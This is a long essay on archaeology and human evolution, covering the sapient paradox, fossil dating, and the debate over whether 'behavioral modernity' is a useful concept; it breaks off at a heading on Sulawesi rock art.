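# Behavioral modernity and the long lag before cumulative technological takeoff

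## The lag and the periods it spans

*Homo sapiens* appears in the African fossil record about 300,000 years ago. For nearly all of the time since, people lived by hunting and gathering, and their tools changed slowly. Art, ornaments and complex tools became common and lasting only within about the last 50,000 years. Farming began about 11,000 years ago, and the first cities appeared some 5,000 years later. Archaeologists use the term "behavioral modernity" for behaviors, such as using symbols and making complex tools, that they take as signs of minds like those of people today, although they dispute which behaviors qualify. The puzzle is why these behaviors, and the farming and cities that followed, came so long after the species first appeared.

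### The sapient paradox

Colin Renfrew, a British archaeologist, named the puzzle the "sapient paradox". His briefest account of it is in the summary of a 2013 talk, *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, from CARTA, a Californian research center that studies human origins. He called the signs of "mind" before farming meagre, except for the cave art of France and Spain, and asked, "So what took so long?" He could not see why rapid building and invention began only 10,000 years ago if the genetic basis of humankind was in place 200,000 years ago.

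Renfrew (2006) set out the reasoning behind the question in an earlier lecture, *Becoming Human*, which drew on genetic studies of living people. Those studies trace everyone outside Africa to groups that left the continent about 60,000 years ago. Their descendants spread to Asia, Australia, Europe and eventually the Americas, and lost touch with one another. Yet people everywhere have the same capacity for language, which Renfrew found hard to explain unless the people who left Africa already had it. He concluded that a child born today differs very little in innate capacities from one born 60,000 years ago. Genes therefore cannot explain why some of those descendants came to have cities, writing and money. He divided the human past into a "speciation phase", in which the body and the genome took their present form, and a "tectonic phase", from the Greek for carpenter, in which people constructed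 new ways of living while their genes hardly changed.

This reasoning gives a latest date for when people acquired the shared capacity, but no earliest date. They may have had it for 10,000 years before they left Africa, or for much longer. Renfrew also changed the start of his tectonic phase, from the departure from Africa about 60,000 years ago in the lecture to the start of farming in the 2013 summary. This change adds about 50,000 years to the gap without any new find.

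In *The sapient paradox*, a review of a volume on the subject for the neurology journal *Brain*, the psychologist Merlin Donald (2009) considered two ways to resolve the paradox. The first is that the last ice age ruled out farming until about 12,000 years ago, and people took it up quickly once they could. The second is that there was no delay, since people invented boats, navigation, painting and sculpture during the supposed lag. On this view, people approached modern life gradually, accumulating tools for thinking until they reached a tipping point. Donald took both explanations seriously but still thought Renfrew had identified something real. Cultural change sped up sharply about 10,000 years ago, and Donald knew of no major change in the brain that could account for it.

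### From the first fossils to the first farms

The lineage that led to *Homo sapiens* is much older than the species. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (2026) cites genetic estimates that put the last common ancestor of living people and Neanderthals, their extinct relatives in Europe and western Asia, at about 765 to 550 ka (thousand years ago).

The usual starting point for *Homo sapiens* is Jebel Irhoud, a site in Morocco. *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco and the pan-African origin of Homo sapiens* (Hublin et al., 2017) dates it to 315,000 years ago, give or take 34,000 years, by thermoluminescence, which measures how long ago a mineral was last heated. The faces, jaws and teeth resemble those of anatomically modern humans (people whose skeletons fall within or close to the range of people living today), but the braincases have a different shape. *Did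 Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* (Scerri et al., 2018) describes them as large enough for a brain of present-day size, but long rather than round like those of living people.

The people of Jebel Irhoud made tools of the Middle Stone Age, the African archaeological period from about 300 to 30 ka. Its hallmark is the prepared core, a block of stone that the toolmaker shaped so that one blow would free a flake of the intended form. According to *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* (Padilla-Iglesias, Xue and colleagues, 2026), such tools appeared in more than one African region at about the same time and did not spread from a single source. The period ended later in some regions than in others. In West Africa, people went on making Middle Stone Age tools into the Holocene, the warm epoch that began about 11,700 years ago, when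 villagers in western Asia were taking up farming.

Two Ethiopian finds, Omo I (at least 233,000 years old) and Herto (about 160,000 years old), fall within this period. So do finds from Blombos Cave in South Africa, where about 70,000 years ago people pierced seashells to make necklaces and cut crossing lines into a piece of ochre, an iron-rich pigment.

Archaeologists use different period names for Europe and Asia, where the Middle Paleolithic roughly matches the Middle Stone Age. Its toolmakers were mostly Neanderthals in Europe but included *Homo sapiens* elsewhere. In American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (2011), the archaeologist John Shea points to modern-looking skeletons, between 120,000 and 80,000 years old, found with Middle Paleolithic tools in the Skhul and Qafzeh caves in Israel.

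The people who gave rise to today's non-African populations spread out of Africa between about 70 and 50 ka, and people had reached Australia by about 45 ka. The Upper Paleolithic of Europe and Asia runs from about 50 to 12 ka. Its sites are rich in blades (long, narrow flakes that toolmakers struck one after another from a single core), bone tools and ornaments, and art. The art includes carved figurines from about 40 ka and the paintings of the Chauvet cave in France, which are more than 30,000 years old. The African counterpart of the Upper Paleolithic is the Later Stone Age.

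All of this happened in the Pleistocene, the epoch of repeated ice ages. The pace changed in the Holocene. Renfrew dates the first settled villages of western Asia to around 11,000 years ago, with crops and herds soon after. People independently began farming millet in north China, rice in south China, maize in Central America and, later, millet in West Africa. Mesopotamia had its first cities not long after 4000 BC and writing soon after.

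### Two lags, and how long they were

The sapient paradox combines two separate gaps. The first is between modern anatomy and the time when symbols and complex technology were common. The second is between that time and farming, with the rapid growth that followed.

The two gaps are worth separating because an explanation of one may not apply to the other. If a change in the brain around 50 ka gave people new abilities, that would explain the first gap but not the second, since the painters of Chauvet would have had those abilities and still lived more than 20,000 years before the first farmers. A warmer and steadier climate after 11,700 years ago might explain the second gap, but it cannot explain why people at Blombos were making necklaces at 70 ka when, as far as anyone knows, nobody at Jebel Irhoud was doing so at 315 ka.

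Neither gap has an agreed length. For the first, much depends on which skull, or which part of a skull, counts as modern:

| Starting point | Date | Years until the Blombos necklaces (about 70 ka) | Years until the Upper Paleolithic (about 50 ka) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jebel Irhoud | about 315 ka | 245,000 | 265,000 |
| Omo I | at least 233 ka | at least 163,000 | at least 183,000 |
| Herto | about 160 ka | 90,000 | 110,000 |
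| Brain shape within today's range | 100 to 35 ka | 30,000 or none | 50,000 or none |

The last row, which uses a date range from *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, matters most for the argument. The first lag is the longest in the table if brain size counts, but there may have been no lag if brain shape counts instead.

The first row is also disputed. Meneganzin, Pievani and Manzi (2022), in *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens*, argue that the Jebel Irhoud people were near the root of the lineage but not yet *Homo sapiens*, citing their long braincase and lack of a chin. On their account, the species began later, when the round braincase evolved fairly quickly in a single population. Part of the dispute is over where to divide a continuous lineage, which no fossil can settle. But accepting their division would make Omo I the new starting point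 and shorten the first lag by roughly 80,000 years.

Estimated dates also change. For years, researchers usually dated Omo I to about 197 ka. In *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa*, Vidal, Lane and colleagues (2022) chemically matched a layer of volcanic ash above the level of the fossil to an eruption of the Shala volcano, some 350 kilometers away. They dated crystals from that eruption to 233 ± 22 ka, and Omo I must be at least as old as the ash.

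By contrast, a skull from Florisbad in South Africa, one of the main pieces of evidence that early *Homo sapiens* lived across the continent, may be some 50,000 years or more younger than previously thought. An earlier team had dated a tooth found with it to about 259,000 years ago. Ecker, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Non-analog environments supported early Homo sapiens in southern Africa*, dated the sediments instead. The skull came from a spring vent that cut through peat about 198,000 years old and lay sealed under sand about 168,000 years old. With the margins of error, the skull is between 212,000 and 154,000 years old.

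The end of the first lag is harder to date than its start, because a behavior's first appearance does not show that it lasted. Shea, drawing on work by the archaeologists Erella Hovers and Anna Belfer-Cohen, notes that signs of modern behavior often appear at a few sites, or for a few thousand years in one region, and then vanish. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence region by region and found no point at which a complete modern "package" arrived. Innovations appeared at different times in different places, and some lasted longer than others. The table's date of 50 ka is therefore a convention taken from the Eurasian record.

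The conventional date for behavioral modernity is about 39,000 years before the first farms. Counting from Blombos instead gives 59,000 years, and counting to the first Mesopotamian cities adds about 5,000 years to either figure. In Australia the second lag did not end in farming or cities, since people there kept hunting and gathering while their culture grew more complex in other ways. Renfrew took this as a warning against treating farming as the natural next step for everybody.

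### Candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed six main kinds of answer.

- The brain changed late, perhaps through a mutation around 50 ka, and earlier people lacked abilities that later people had.
- Knowledge accumulates slowly at first, because most inventions depend on earlier inventions.
- Populations were too small or too scattered to produce many new ideas or to hold on to the ones they had.
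- People did not copy and teach reliably enough for improvements to survive.
- Ice-age climates made farming impossible and kept breaking up the populations that might have built on earlier work.
- The lag is partly an illusion, because most of what early people made has rotted away or lies where nobody has dug.

The second, third and fourth answers concern cumulative culture, the knowledge that people build up over generations beyond what any one of them could work out alone. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes its distinguishing property as a "ratchet" effect, in which culture accumulates without slipping back. Chimpanzees also have traditions, but nobody has yet found them building up to tools of more than three parts.

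Several of these answers can be true at once, and some can contribute to others. A drought might split a population into small bands, and one band might then lose its few skilled toolmakers before they had taught anyone. An archaeologist would later find a technique that flourished for a while and disappeared. Scerri and Will favor such a mixture. They think that people across Africa had similar mental capacities but expressed them in varying ways, and that much depended on how large and connected populations were. They also think those populations took many millennia to reach the critical mass that the ratchet requires. If they are right, an ability lay partly unused until something else arrived to complete it. Forecasters of AI progress call this situation an overhang.

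The first answer fits less easily with such a mixture, because people at 100 ka either could or could not have learned to do what people did at 40 ka.

Renfrew's own answer applies mainly to the second lag. Heller, in *Colin Renfrew, Prehistory*, quotes his view that the decisive turn in prehistory came with sedentism, living all year in a permanent home. In the 2006 lecture Renfrew explained how this might work in western Asia. People who own herds, sow fields and build houses need rules about who may use them, and so they arrive at ideas of property. They have to guard stored grain and hides and, in time, pass them on. Trade in such goods leads to standard weights, which let people fix exchange rates between commodities. He had first thought that this sequence might hold generally, but later decided that it was only one way of constructing a society. It is a plausible account of why change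 sped up once people had settled, but explaining why they settled so late requires going back to the other candidates.

### Behavior and capacity

Archaeologists recover traces of what people did, which may be less than they were able to do. The oldest securely dated shell necklace gives a minimum age for the ability to make one. The ability could be older, because people at sites without necklaces may have had no use for them or may have strung them from seeds that rotted.

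Shea, who makes stone tools himself, notes that people in parts of rural eastern Africa still knock sharp flakes off river pebbles when they need a cutting edge. The results can be indistinguishable from the work of *Homo habilis* or *Homo erectus*, far older species with smaller brains, so an archaeologist who had only the flakes would badly underrate their makers. Shea also surveyed stone tools from eastern African sites between 284,000 and 6,000 years old and found that they lack the ground and polished edges that people in Australia were making more than 30,000 years ago. Nobody infers from this that eastern Africans of 6,000 years ago had inferior minds, and Shea sees no better reason to infer it about people of 200,000 years ago.

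How much a lack of symbolic artifacts proves depends on how likely capable people were to leave any. Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, an anthropologist at Durham University, examined the belongings of three present-day African forager groups to find out. Stibbard-Hawkes found that these people, whose behavior is unquestionably modern, would leave little lasting evidence of symbolic behavior. They own few things, perhaps because they move often. If that is typical of mobile foragers, the lack of ornaments at a single early site is very weak evidence that its occupants were less capable.

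Many such sites together would provide more evidence, but few are known. Vidal and colleagues count only eight sites in all of Africa with possible early modern human fossils from between about 350 and 130 ka. Sites with tools but no skeletons are far more common. However, Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues describe the record of central and western Africa as patchy and heavily disturbed, and advise caution about anything that seems to be missing from it.

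This caution has a drawback, because if no absence could ever count against an early capacity, no excavation could test the claim that it existed. Tattersall (2008), in *An Evolutionary Framework for the Acquisition of Symbolic Cognition by Homo sapiens*, proposed that our species had the potential for symbolic thought from its origin, but that people discovered it much later, through culture. A defender of a late mutation would expect much the same archaeological sequence, with few or no symbols for a long time and then many, so artifacts alone will not easily separate the two explanations. Longrich, in *When did humans evolve to become fully human?*, explicitly distinguishes skulls and genes, which are evidence about brains, from artifacts, which are evidence about culture. But a skull preserves only the size and outer shape of the brain.

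## What counts as modern behavior

For decades archaeologists looked for signs of modern minds using a list of traits. The list varied but usually included blades, bone tools, ornaments, pigment, art, burials, materials carried over long distances, fishing, and living spaces divided by task. If a site had many of these, archaeologists considered its occupants behaviorally modern.

### Where the list came from

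The list essentially describes the European Upper Paleolithic. Archaeologists began studying the Paleolithic in Europe, where they found Upper Paleolithic tools only with *Homo sapiens* and older kinds of tool with other species. They naturally concluded that whatever distinguished the Upper Paleolithic also distinguished modern people. But as John Shea recounts in *American Scientist*, archaeologists who went to Africa and Asia in the 1920s and 1930s soon found *Homo sapiens* with the older kinds of tool, so either these people were not yet modern or the list described one region's way of life.

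*Past Materials, Past Minds*, a review of the philosophy of human-origins research, retells a thought experiment by Shea. If the first archaeologists had been Polynesians, their list of modern behaviors might have included ocean-going boats, navigation by the stars, deep-sea fishing and feather cloaks. They might have dismissed the cave art and beads of Ice Age Europe as a local peculiarity.

In *The origin of modern human behavior* (2003), Christopher Henshilwood and Curtis Marean criticized the list, arguing that many of its traits have explanations that do not involve the mind. People in Ice Age Europe, for example, needed warm shelters that people in the African tropics did not. A group may turn to fish and small animals because its population has outgrown the supply of big game. Bone tools and burials are also more likely to survive at younger sites. For some traits, nobody had explained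 why a modern mind would be necessary.

Blades illustrate the last problem. Archaeologists widely believed that making blades gave toolmakers more cutting edge from a given weight of stone. Shea reports in American Scientist that experiments by Metin Eren and colleagues have disproved this. He thinks toolmakers more likely valued blades for their regular shape, which makes them easy to attach to a handle. Whether a handle is worth adding depends on the job, since it adds leverage but limits how the tool can move and how much of it the user can resharpen.

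Henshilwood and Marean kept the concept of modernity but proposed to define it by the use of symbols to organize social life, and to look for it in objects that store information outside the brain. A stranger might learn the wearer's rank or group from a necklace without asking, and children might learn the same code from it years later. Kuipers, Zwart and Soressi (2026), in *Symbolism Without Symbols*, link this idea of external storage to Merlin Donald and the archaeologist Lyn Wadley. The symbolic definition reduced a long list to one criterion, so identifying modern behavior came to depend largely on whether archaeologists can recognize a symbol and what they can infer from it about its maker.

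### What a bead can show

In 2004 Henshilwood and colleagues argued that 41 pierced shells from Blombos Cave were evidence of language. *Past Materials, Past Minds* lays out the steps of their argument. They first showed that the shells were beads. The snails lived many kilometers from the cave, only adult shells were present, and the wear matched rubbing against thread. They then took the beads to be ornaments, and therefore symbols. Finally, they argued that people could not have shared the meaning of such symbols without a language with full syntax.

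The linguist Rudolf Botha accepted that the shells might well be beads but questioned the conclusions drawn from them. People can wear beads as a mark of membership without using them as symbols. Complex meanings also do not require complex grammar. Riau Indonesian, a colloquial language, has no separate classes of verbs and adjectives, yet its speakers express complicated ideas in it.

Botha's first objection relies on a distinction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. An index is a sign connected to its object by cause or regular association, as smoke is to fire. A symbol is a sign only by convention, like the dove that stands for peace. Kuipers and colleagues argue that most ancient ornaments are better understood as indexes. If people regularly wore certain beads at certain gatherings, the beads would indicate who belonged there, even if no one had agreed on a meaning.

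Some animal behavior would pass the usual archaeological tests for symbols, which require behavior to be useless, arbitrary and locally distinctive. A chimpanzee named Julie began putting a blade of grass in her ear, and others in her group copied her and kept doing it after she died. Sperm whale clans have distinctive patterns of calls that identify their members. Archaeologists who accept beads as proof of symbolic thought must either credit these animals with it too or explain why beads are better evidence.

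Sterelny and Hiscock (2025), in *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a person would have to learn. Their example is an ochre pattern painted on a shield. If members of one group always carry that pattern, anyone who sees them often enough will connect the pattern with the group by simple association, much as a dog learns that a leash means a walk. This does not require the sophisticated grasp of other minds that one influential view calls for. On that view, the painter must intend others to recognize what the pattern is meant to convey, and they must work out that intention.

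This suggests another reason why symbols became common. Badges are of little use in a small, isolated community where everyone knows everyone, but they become useful once people regularly meet others they know slightly or not at all. Sterelny and Hiscock therefore read the increase in ornaments and pigment as a sign of larger and better-connected societies, which would also explain why the record is so patchy. Their argument better explains how people could read a badge than how they could invent one, since somebody had to think of painting the shield and others had to keep to the pattern. They also accept that some symbols may require more than association.

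Defenders of symbols as a marker of mind reasonably reply that the evidence should be considered together. People spent time collecting, carrying home and piercing shells when they could have been getting food. *Past Materials, Past Minds* grants that beads alone prove little, but finds it harder to deny symbolic thought to people who also left statuettes, musical instruments and cave paintings. Some of these objects are also hard to explain by association, such as the ivory "lion-man" from Hohlenstein-Stadel in Germany, which combines a lion with a human and so represents something its carver can never have seen.

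The reply works best for the Upper Paleolithic, where all these things occur. It gives weaker support to claims about Blombos, where the evidence is mainly beads and engraved ochre. Even if the objects show that their makers had some special ability, researchers disagree about which one. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, tabulated what different scholars infer from different artifacts, and beads appear as evidence of language, working memory and creative thought.

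### Variability instead of modernity

In *Homo sapiens is as homo sapiens was* (2011), Shea argued that archaeologists should stop searching for modernity, because the concept treats it as a quality that people either have or lack, based on what Ice Age Europeans happened to do. He proposed studying variability instead, meaning how much behavior differs from place to place and over time, which archaeologists can measure anywhere. If people became modern around 50 ka, those who lived later should have varied more in their behavior than the earliest *Homo sapiens*, and archaeologists can test this.

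Shea tested this with his survey of stone tools from eastern Africa, which has the longest continuous archaeological record of the species. He used a scheme by the British archaeologist Grahame Clark, who sorted ways of working stone into five "modes":

- Mode 1: flakes struck from pebbles as the need arises.
- Mode 2: large tools worked on both faces, such as hand axes.
- Mode 3: flakes struck from prepared cores.
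- Mode 4: blades struck from a cone-shaped core.
- Mode 5: tiny triangles, crescents and other shapes for setting into handles and shafts.

For each collection of tools, Shea noted which modes were present. He found wide variation among collections of all ages, with no steady accumulation of modes or sudden expansion over time. He attributes the variation to people's circumstances. For instance, large tools worked on both faces tend to go with frequent moves, while tiny, light, adaptable ones would have suited people who faced an unpredictable climate. He concluded that behavioral modernity has "no further value" to research on human origins.

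An imaginary rock shelter in eastern Africa shows how far this method can diverge from a trait list. Suppose that people stayed there four times and left the following:

| Age of layer | Traits from the list | Ways of working stone |
|---|---|---|
| 130 ka | none | modes 1, 2 and 3 |
| 120 ka | pigment | modes 1 and 3 |
| 110 ka | blades | modes 1, 3 and 4 |
| 100 ka | blades; stone from 100 kilometers away | modes 1 and 4 |

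The shelter has three of the nine traits, and no layer has more than two. An archaeologist using the list would probably conclude that the occupants were not yet modern, though perhaps becoming so, since the score rises from zero to two.

To judge variability, the archaeologist needs a comparison. Suppose a second shelter nearby, in use between 10,000 and 6,000 years ago, also has four layers, in which four modes appear in four different combinations. Nobody doubts that its occupants had modern minds. The older shelter is just as variable and shows no trend from bottom to top, so the archaeologist finds no difference in behavior that would need to be explained by a difference in minds.

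The verdicts differ because the six missing traits count against the occupants on the list but don't affect Shea's variability score. Ignoring missing traits is an advantage if the ornaments rotted or the occupants had no use for any. But the score would be the same if the occupants were incapable of making ornaments, which would be a serious defect in the method.

Shea's result relies on Clark's scheme, which he calls a crude instrument. The scheme has only five modes of stoneworking, so an archaeologist could give the same score to people with bows, boats and pottery as to people with none of them. His finding is evidence against a revolution in stoneworking in eastern Africa, but much weaker evidence that nothing else changed.

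Shea later preferred to measure complexity. In a 2018 CARTA talk, *Behavioral Modernity vs. Complexity*, he said that variation in stone tools began to grow more complex after 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, around the time our species originated. He thought this most likely reflected a developing relationship between technology and spoken language. He was therefore also inferring a mental capacity from artifacts, and that inference needs as much support as the one from beads.

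### The range of recorded foragers

Sterelny and Hiscock keep the idea of an endpoint, but they count a past population as behaviorally modern once its way of life falls within the range of the mobile forager cultures that anthropologists have recorded. These foragers lived in many parts of the world before farming and settled life displaced them. No single trait is essential, because the recorded cultures differ so much.

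They think the behavior of *Homo sapiens* fell within the range seen in recorded foragers no later than the second half of the last ice age, roughly 60,000 to 12,000 years ago. Lasting differences between neighboring regions are perhaps the most important sign, in their view. People in northern Australia, for example, made axes with ground edges while people in the south did not, although no obvious barrier separated them. One possible exception to the match with recorded foragers is that large fish weirs, long fences for driving game and boats that took hundreds of days of skilled labor are so far known only from the Holocene.

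Sterelny and Hiscock attribute the change mainly to four social and economic factors that reinforced one another. One is contact between groups, which stayed open to each other through kinship systems, exchange and shared rituals that people had built up over generations. Without this openness, greater population density would not have been enough, because groups as closed as those of great apes would only have competed harder.

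Childhood also mattered. From about age four to twelve, forager children spend most of the day in mixed-age playgroups, where they practice using small or borrowed tools with little adult supervision. Children learn effectively this way, but adults must forage well enough to support them while they do.

Technology made more technology possible. People who can make twine can also make nets, snares, bows and boats. But they need time to spare from getting food, because an early, feeble bow is worse than a good javelin, and a hungry group cannot spend months improving it. Learning can also change how people think, as it does when someone learns to read.

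People before the Middle Stone Age already knew how to prepare cores and attach stone points to handles, but rarely did so. An obvious objection is that these skills may have been at the limit of their abilities. Sterelny and Hiscock offer an economic explanation instead. When only a few people can make a tool, it is hard to obtain, children seldom get to play with it, and a few unlucky deaths can end the craft. They concede that they cannot rule out a change in the brain, and claim only that social, demographic and environmental causes are sufficient without one.

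Their definition is also hard to apply, because the foragers Stibbard-Hawkes studied fall within the modern range but would leave very little for an archaeologist to find.

### What would be lost

Shea compares the division of *Homo sapiens* into archaic and modern people to the discredited concept of race, because both rank people by type. Dropping the division would end that ranking and free archaeologists to ask why particular people did particular things. But they would still need a way to describe the difference between an archaeological record with hardly any ornaments or images and one with many, and to ask what caused it.

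Comparing *Homo sapiens* with Neanderthals requires a common standard. *Behavioural modernity is dead* (2025), a commentary on Stibbard-Hawkes's article, calls for a new version of the concept that covers both living and extinct populations. That requires separating behavioral modernity from biological modernity, so that anatomy does not determine whether a species qualifies as behaviorally modern.

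In *'Behavioral modernity' as a process, not an event, in the human niche*, Kissel and Fuentes keep the term but give up the search for a starting date. They argue that the main traits arose at different times across the Middle Pleistocene, which ended about 130,000 years ago, and only more recently came together as one package in a single species. If so, the first lag is the time people took to combine and keep behaviors that they or their relatives already had, and its length does not necessarily show when anyone became capable of them.

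## Excavations in Europe and the idea of a human revolution

The best evidence that modern behavior appeared suddenly comes from European caves. Many have Middle Paleolithic layers, which Neanderthals left over tens of thousands of years, beneath Upper Paleolithic layers with blades, beads and carved ivory. This contrast inspired the human revolution model, in which modern behavior appeared suddenly about 50 to 40 ka. Its proponents usually attribute this to a change in the human mind.

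### What changed in the European layers

The Cambridge archaeologist Paul Mellars did much to document the contrast. In *Archaeology and the Origins of Modern Humans* (2002), he listed twelve changes that occurred between 43,000 and 35,000 radiocarbon years ago, or roughly 46,000 to 40,000 calendar years ago.

Several of the changes concern tools. Toolmakers switched from flakes to blades and bladelets (very small blades), and made new tools such as end-scrapers, probably for working skins. They also carved bone, antler and ivory into a wide range of standard shapes, probably including points for hunting weapons, whereas Neanderthals had shaped hardly any bone tools. Mellars suspected that blade makers had learned to place a punch between the hammer and the core. But some of the earliest blade makers in Europe, at Bacho Kiro Cave in Bulgaria, struck the core directly with a hard hammer, according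 to *Curated character of the Initial Upper Palaeolithic lithic artefact assemblages* (2024).

People also began making ornaments in large numbers. They pierced animal teeth and seashells and carved beads from ivory and soft stone. Some of the shells came from several hundred kilometers away. In the Swabian caves of southern Germany, people carved animals and the lion-man from mammoth ivory, the earliest around 40 ka. One of these caves, Geissenklösterle, also contained bird-bone flutes. Other people painted the walls of caves such as Chauvet. Mellars also included, more tentatively, the first European burials with grave goods.

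It is uncertain how closely these changes cluster in time because, as Mellars acknowledged, radiocarbon dating is difficult for this period. So little of the original carbon-14 remains after 40,000 years that slight contamination can make a sample seem thousands of years too young.

### Mellars's case for a revolution

Mellars's argument relies on how many of these changes there were and how closely they coincided, since any one of them might have an ordinary explanation. In *The Emergence of Biologically Modern Populations in Europe*, Mellars (1996) also contrasted Neanderthal technology, which had changed remarkably little in about 200,000 years, with that of Upper Paleolithic people, who made conspicuous changes to their tools every 3,000 to 5,000 years or less.

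Europe also allows an unusually direct comparison between Neanderthals and Upper Paleolithic people, because they lived in the same places. A cold climate cannot easily explain why Upper Paleolithic people carved ivory beads, since Neanderthals had lived through European ice ages without doing so.

Mellars argued mainly from timing, since art and ornaments appear in each region of Europe at about the same time as the first modern skeletons. Some archaeologists thought that the last Neanderthals had invented parts of Upper Paleolithic technology independently. Mellars accepted that Neanderthals could adapt and might have picked up techniques spreading ahead of modern humans. But he found it highly improbable that, after some 250,000 years in Europe, they had independently invented the whole range of techniques just as modern humans arrived.

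Mellars argued in 1996 that many of the changes in the "human revolution" could have followed from population growth. The number of occupied sites rose sharply in southwestern France, northern Spain and parts of central and eastern Europe, and the DNA of living Europeans pointed to a population expansion around 40,000 years ago. Denser populations would have lived in larger groups, with more specialized roles, firmer territories and more elaborate kinship. People in such groups would have had more reason to wear ornaments that showed who they were. He thought more complex language was almost certainly important too, but he considered innate intelligence a separate question that archaeologists could hardly answer.

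### Newcomers with an existing culture

A sharp break between layers may mean only that new people moved in. An archaeologist digging at Sydney Cove would find Aboriginal stone tools giving way to brick, glass and iron soon after 1788, when British ships arrived. The British brought technology that people elsewhere had already developed over thousands of years, so the archaeologist could not tell from the break whether they differed from Aboriginal people in innate ability.

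Mellars's argument about timing supports a similar conclusion for Europe. The more closely the new behaviors coincide with the arrival of new people, the more likely it is that those people brought them, and the less archaeologists can learn from the European layers about how the behaviors began. Mellars conceded in 1996 that his focus on Europe "neatly side-stepped" how, where and why the behaviors first evolved. By 2002 he dated many of the technological features at least 20,000 to 30,000 years earlier in Africa than in Europe.

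Critics have sometimes missed this. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected the human revolution model in 2000 on the grounds that modern behavior emerged gradually and that it emerged in Africa. Longa (2009), in *Una nota crítica sobre “La revolución que no fue”*, replied that practically none of the model's defenders had claimed a European origin. He examined four authors whom McBrearty and Brooks had cited:

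- Jared Diamond, who wrote of a "great leap forward" in Europe, thought a similar leap had already happened in Africa and the Near East, over some tens of thousands of years.
- Richard Klein, who suspected a genetic cause, described the European Upper Paleolithic as an outgrowth of a change in Africa perhaps 5,000 years earlier.
- Ofer Bar-Yosef looked for the source in East Africa or the Levant.
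- Mellars had discussed early modern-looking technology from southern Africa as far back as 1989.

Longa is right about where these authors placed the change. But he accepts the other criticism, that it was gradual, which is more damaging because Klein and Bar-Yosef thought the original change was abrupt wherever it happened. The European layers cannot settle that dispute, because a culture that people took 200,000 years to assemble in Africa would appear in Europe just as suddenly as one that took 5,000.

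### The first *Homo sapiens* in Europe

Since Mellars wrote, geneticists have read the DNA of some of the newcomers. The best-documented group used a cave at Ranis in Germany, where excavators in the 1930s found leaf-shaped stone points. Similar tools occur as far away as Britain, and archaeologists disagreed about whether Neanderthals or *Homo sapiens* had made them.

Mylopotamitaki, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Homo sapiens reached the higher latitudes of Europe by 45,000 years ago*, answered the question for Ranis. They dug beneath a fallen rock 1.7 meters thick that had stopped the earlier excavators, and they used the shapes and proteins of bone fragments from both excavations to identify human remains. They found 13 human bones, and all 11 they tested contained *Homo sapiens* mitochondrial DNA, the small part of the genome that children inherit from their mothers. The layers with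 the points date to between about 47,500 and 43,300 years ago. These people lived through winters like those of the subarctic, but they visited the cave only briefly and left few artifacts.

Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, analyzed more of the genome from six people at Ranis and from a woman whose skull came from Zlatý kůň in Czechia. Two of the Ranis individuals were a mother and her young daughter. The Czech woman, although her remains lay 230 kilometers away, was a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of the mother. All of them belonged to an isolated population of a few hundred people, which left no detectable descendants. Other early groups also disappeared:

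| Remains | Approximate age | Stone tools found with them | Genetic contribution to later people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranis, Germany | 45 ka | Blade and leaf points | None detected |
| Zlatý kůň, Czechia | 45 ka | None securely linked | None detected |
| Bacho Kiro, Bulgaria | 44 ka | Long blades | Related groups contributed to people in East Asia and the Americas, but left no lasting trace in Europe |
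| Ust'-Ishim, Siberia | 44 ka | None | None detected |
| Peștera cu Oase, Romania | 40 ka | None securely linked | None detected |

*Homo sapiens* may have arrived even earlier. Excavators at Grotte Mandrin in southeastern France have attributed a child's tooth from about 54 ka to the species, but nobody has confirmed this with DNA.

These finds complicate Mellars's account, in which the new behaviors arrive with the spread of modern people. The Aurignacian, the tradition of the Swabian carvings, began around 43 ka, according to *The ecology, subsistence and diet of ~45,000-year-old Homo sapiens at Ilsenhöhle* (2024), so people were living at Ranis and Bacho Kiro before it started. *Initial Upper Palaeolithic humans in Europe had recent Neanderthal ancestry* (2021) reports no clear technological connection between the Bacho Kiro tools and the Aurignacian beyond a shared focus on blades, and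 describes the European record as consistent with populations replacing one another more than once. Mellars's twelve changes therefore span several arrivals, and innovation may look faster than it was partly because peoples with different traditions succeeded one another.

The genomes also help date the common ancestry of people outside Africa, all of whom have some Neanderthal DNA. People who mixed with Neanderthals passed on long stretches of that DNA, which broke into shorter pieces over the generations. Sümer and colleagues calculated from the length of these pieces that the mixing took place 56 to 98 generations before the Ranis and Zlatý kůň people lived. At 29 years per generation, that is about 1,600 to 2,800 years. Adding this to the radiocarbon age of one Ranis man, between 46,600 and 43,400 years, dates the mixing to 49 to 45 ka.

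All non-Africans sequenced so far have Neanderthal DNA from this same episode, so their ancestors must still have formed one population at the time. Sümer and colleagues conclude that modern humans who lived outside Africa before about 50 ka belonged to different populations.

### Staggered traits in Asia and Australia

In Asia and Australia, the parts of the modern package often appear separately, although they should appear together wherever people settled if one people had carried the complete package out of Africa. About 100,000 years ago, the people of Skhul and Qafzeh made Middle Paleolithic tools but buried some of their dead with deer antlers or a boar's jaw, and those at Qafzeh also had pierced seashells. Mellars noted the same combination in Australia, where early people made broadly Middle Paleolithic stone tools but covered a body at Lake Mungo with red ochre. He dated the burial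 to 60,000 years ago, citing earlier work, though later work favors about 40,000. Mellars inferred that the capacity for symbols may have changed before stoneworking did.

In southern China, the earliest clear stone-tool evidence that *Homo sapiens* had arrived dates only to 43 ka. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* (2026) identifies it at Yahuai Cave, where people made very small tools from natural glass. People on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi made a similar shift to smaller tools around 40 ka. These dates will probably change as archaeologists dig more sites, since the record in both regions is much thinner than in Europe. For now, the tight cluster that inspired the revolution model looks more European than worldwide.

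### The rock art of Sulawesi

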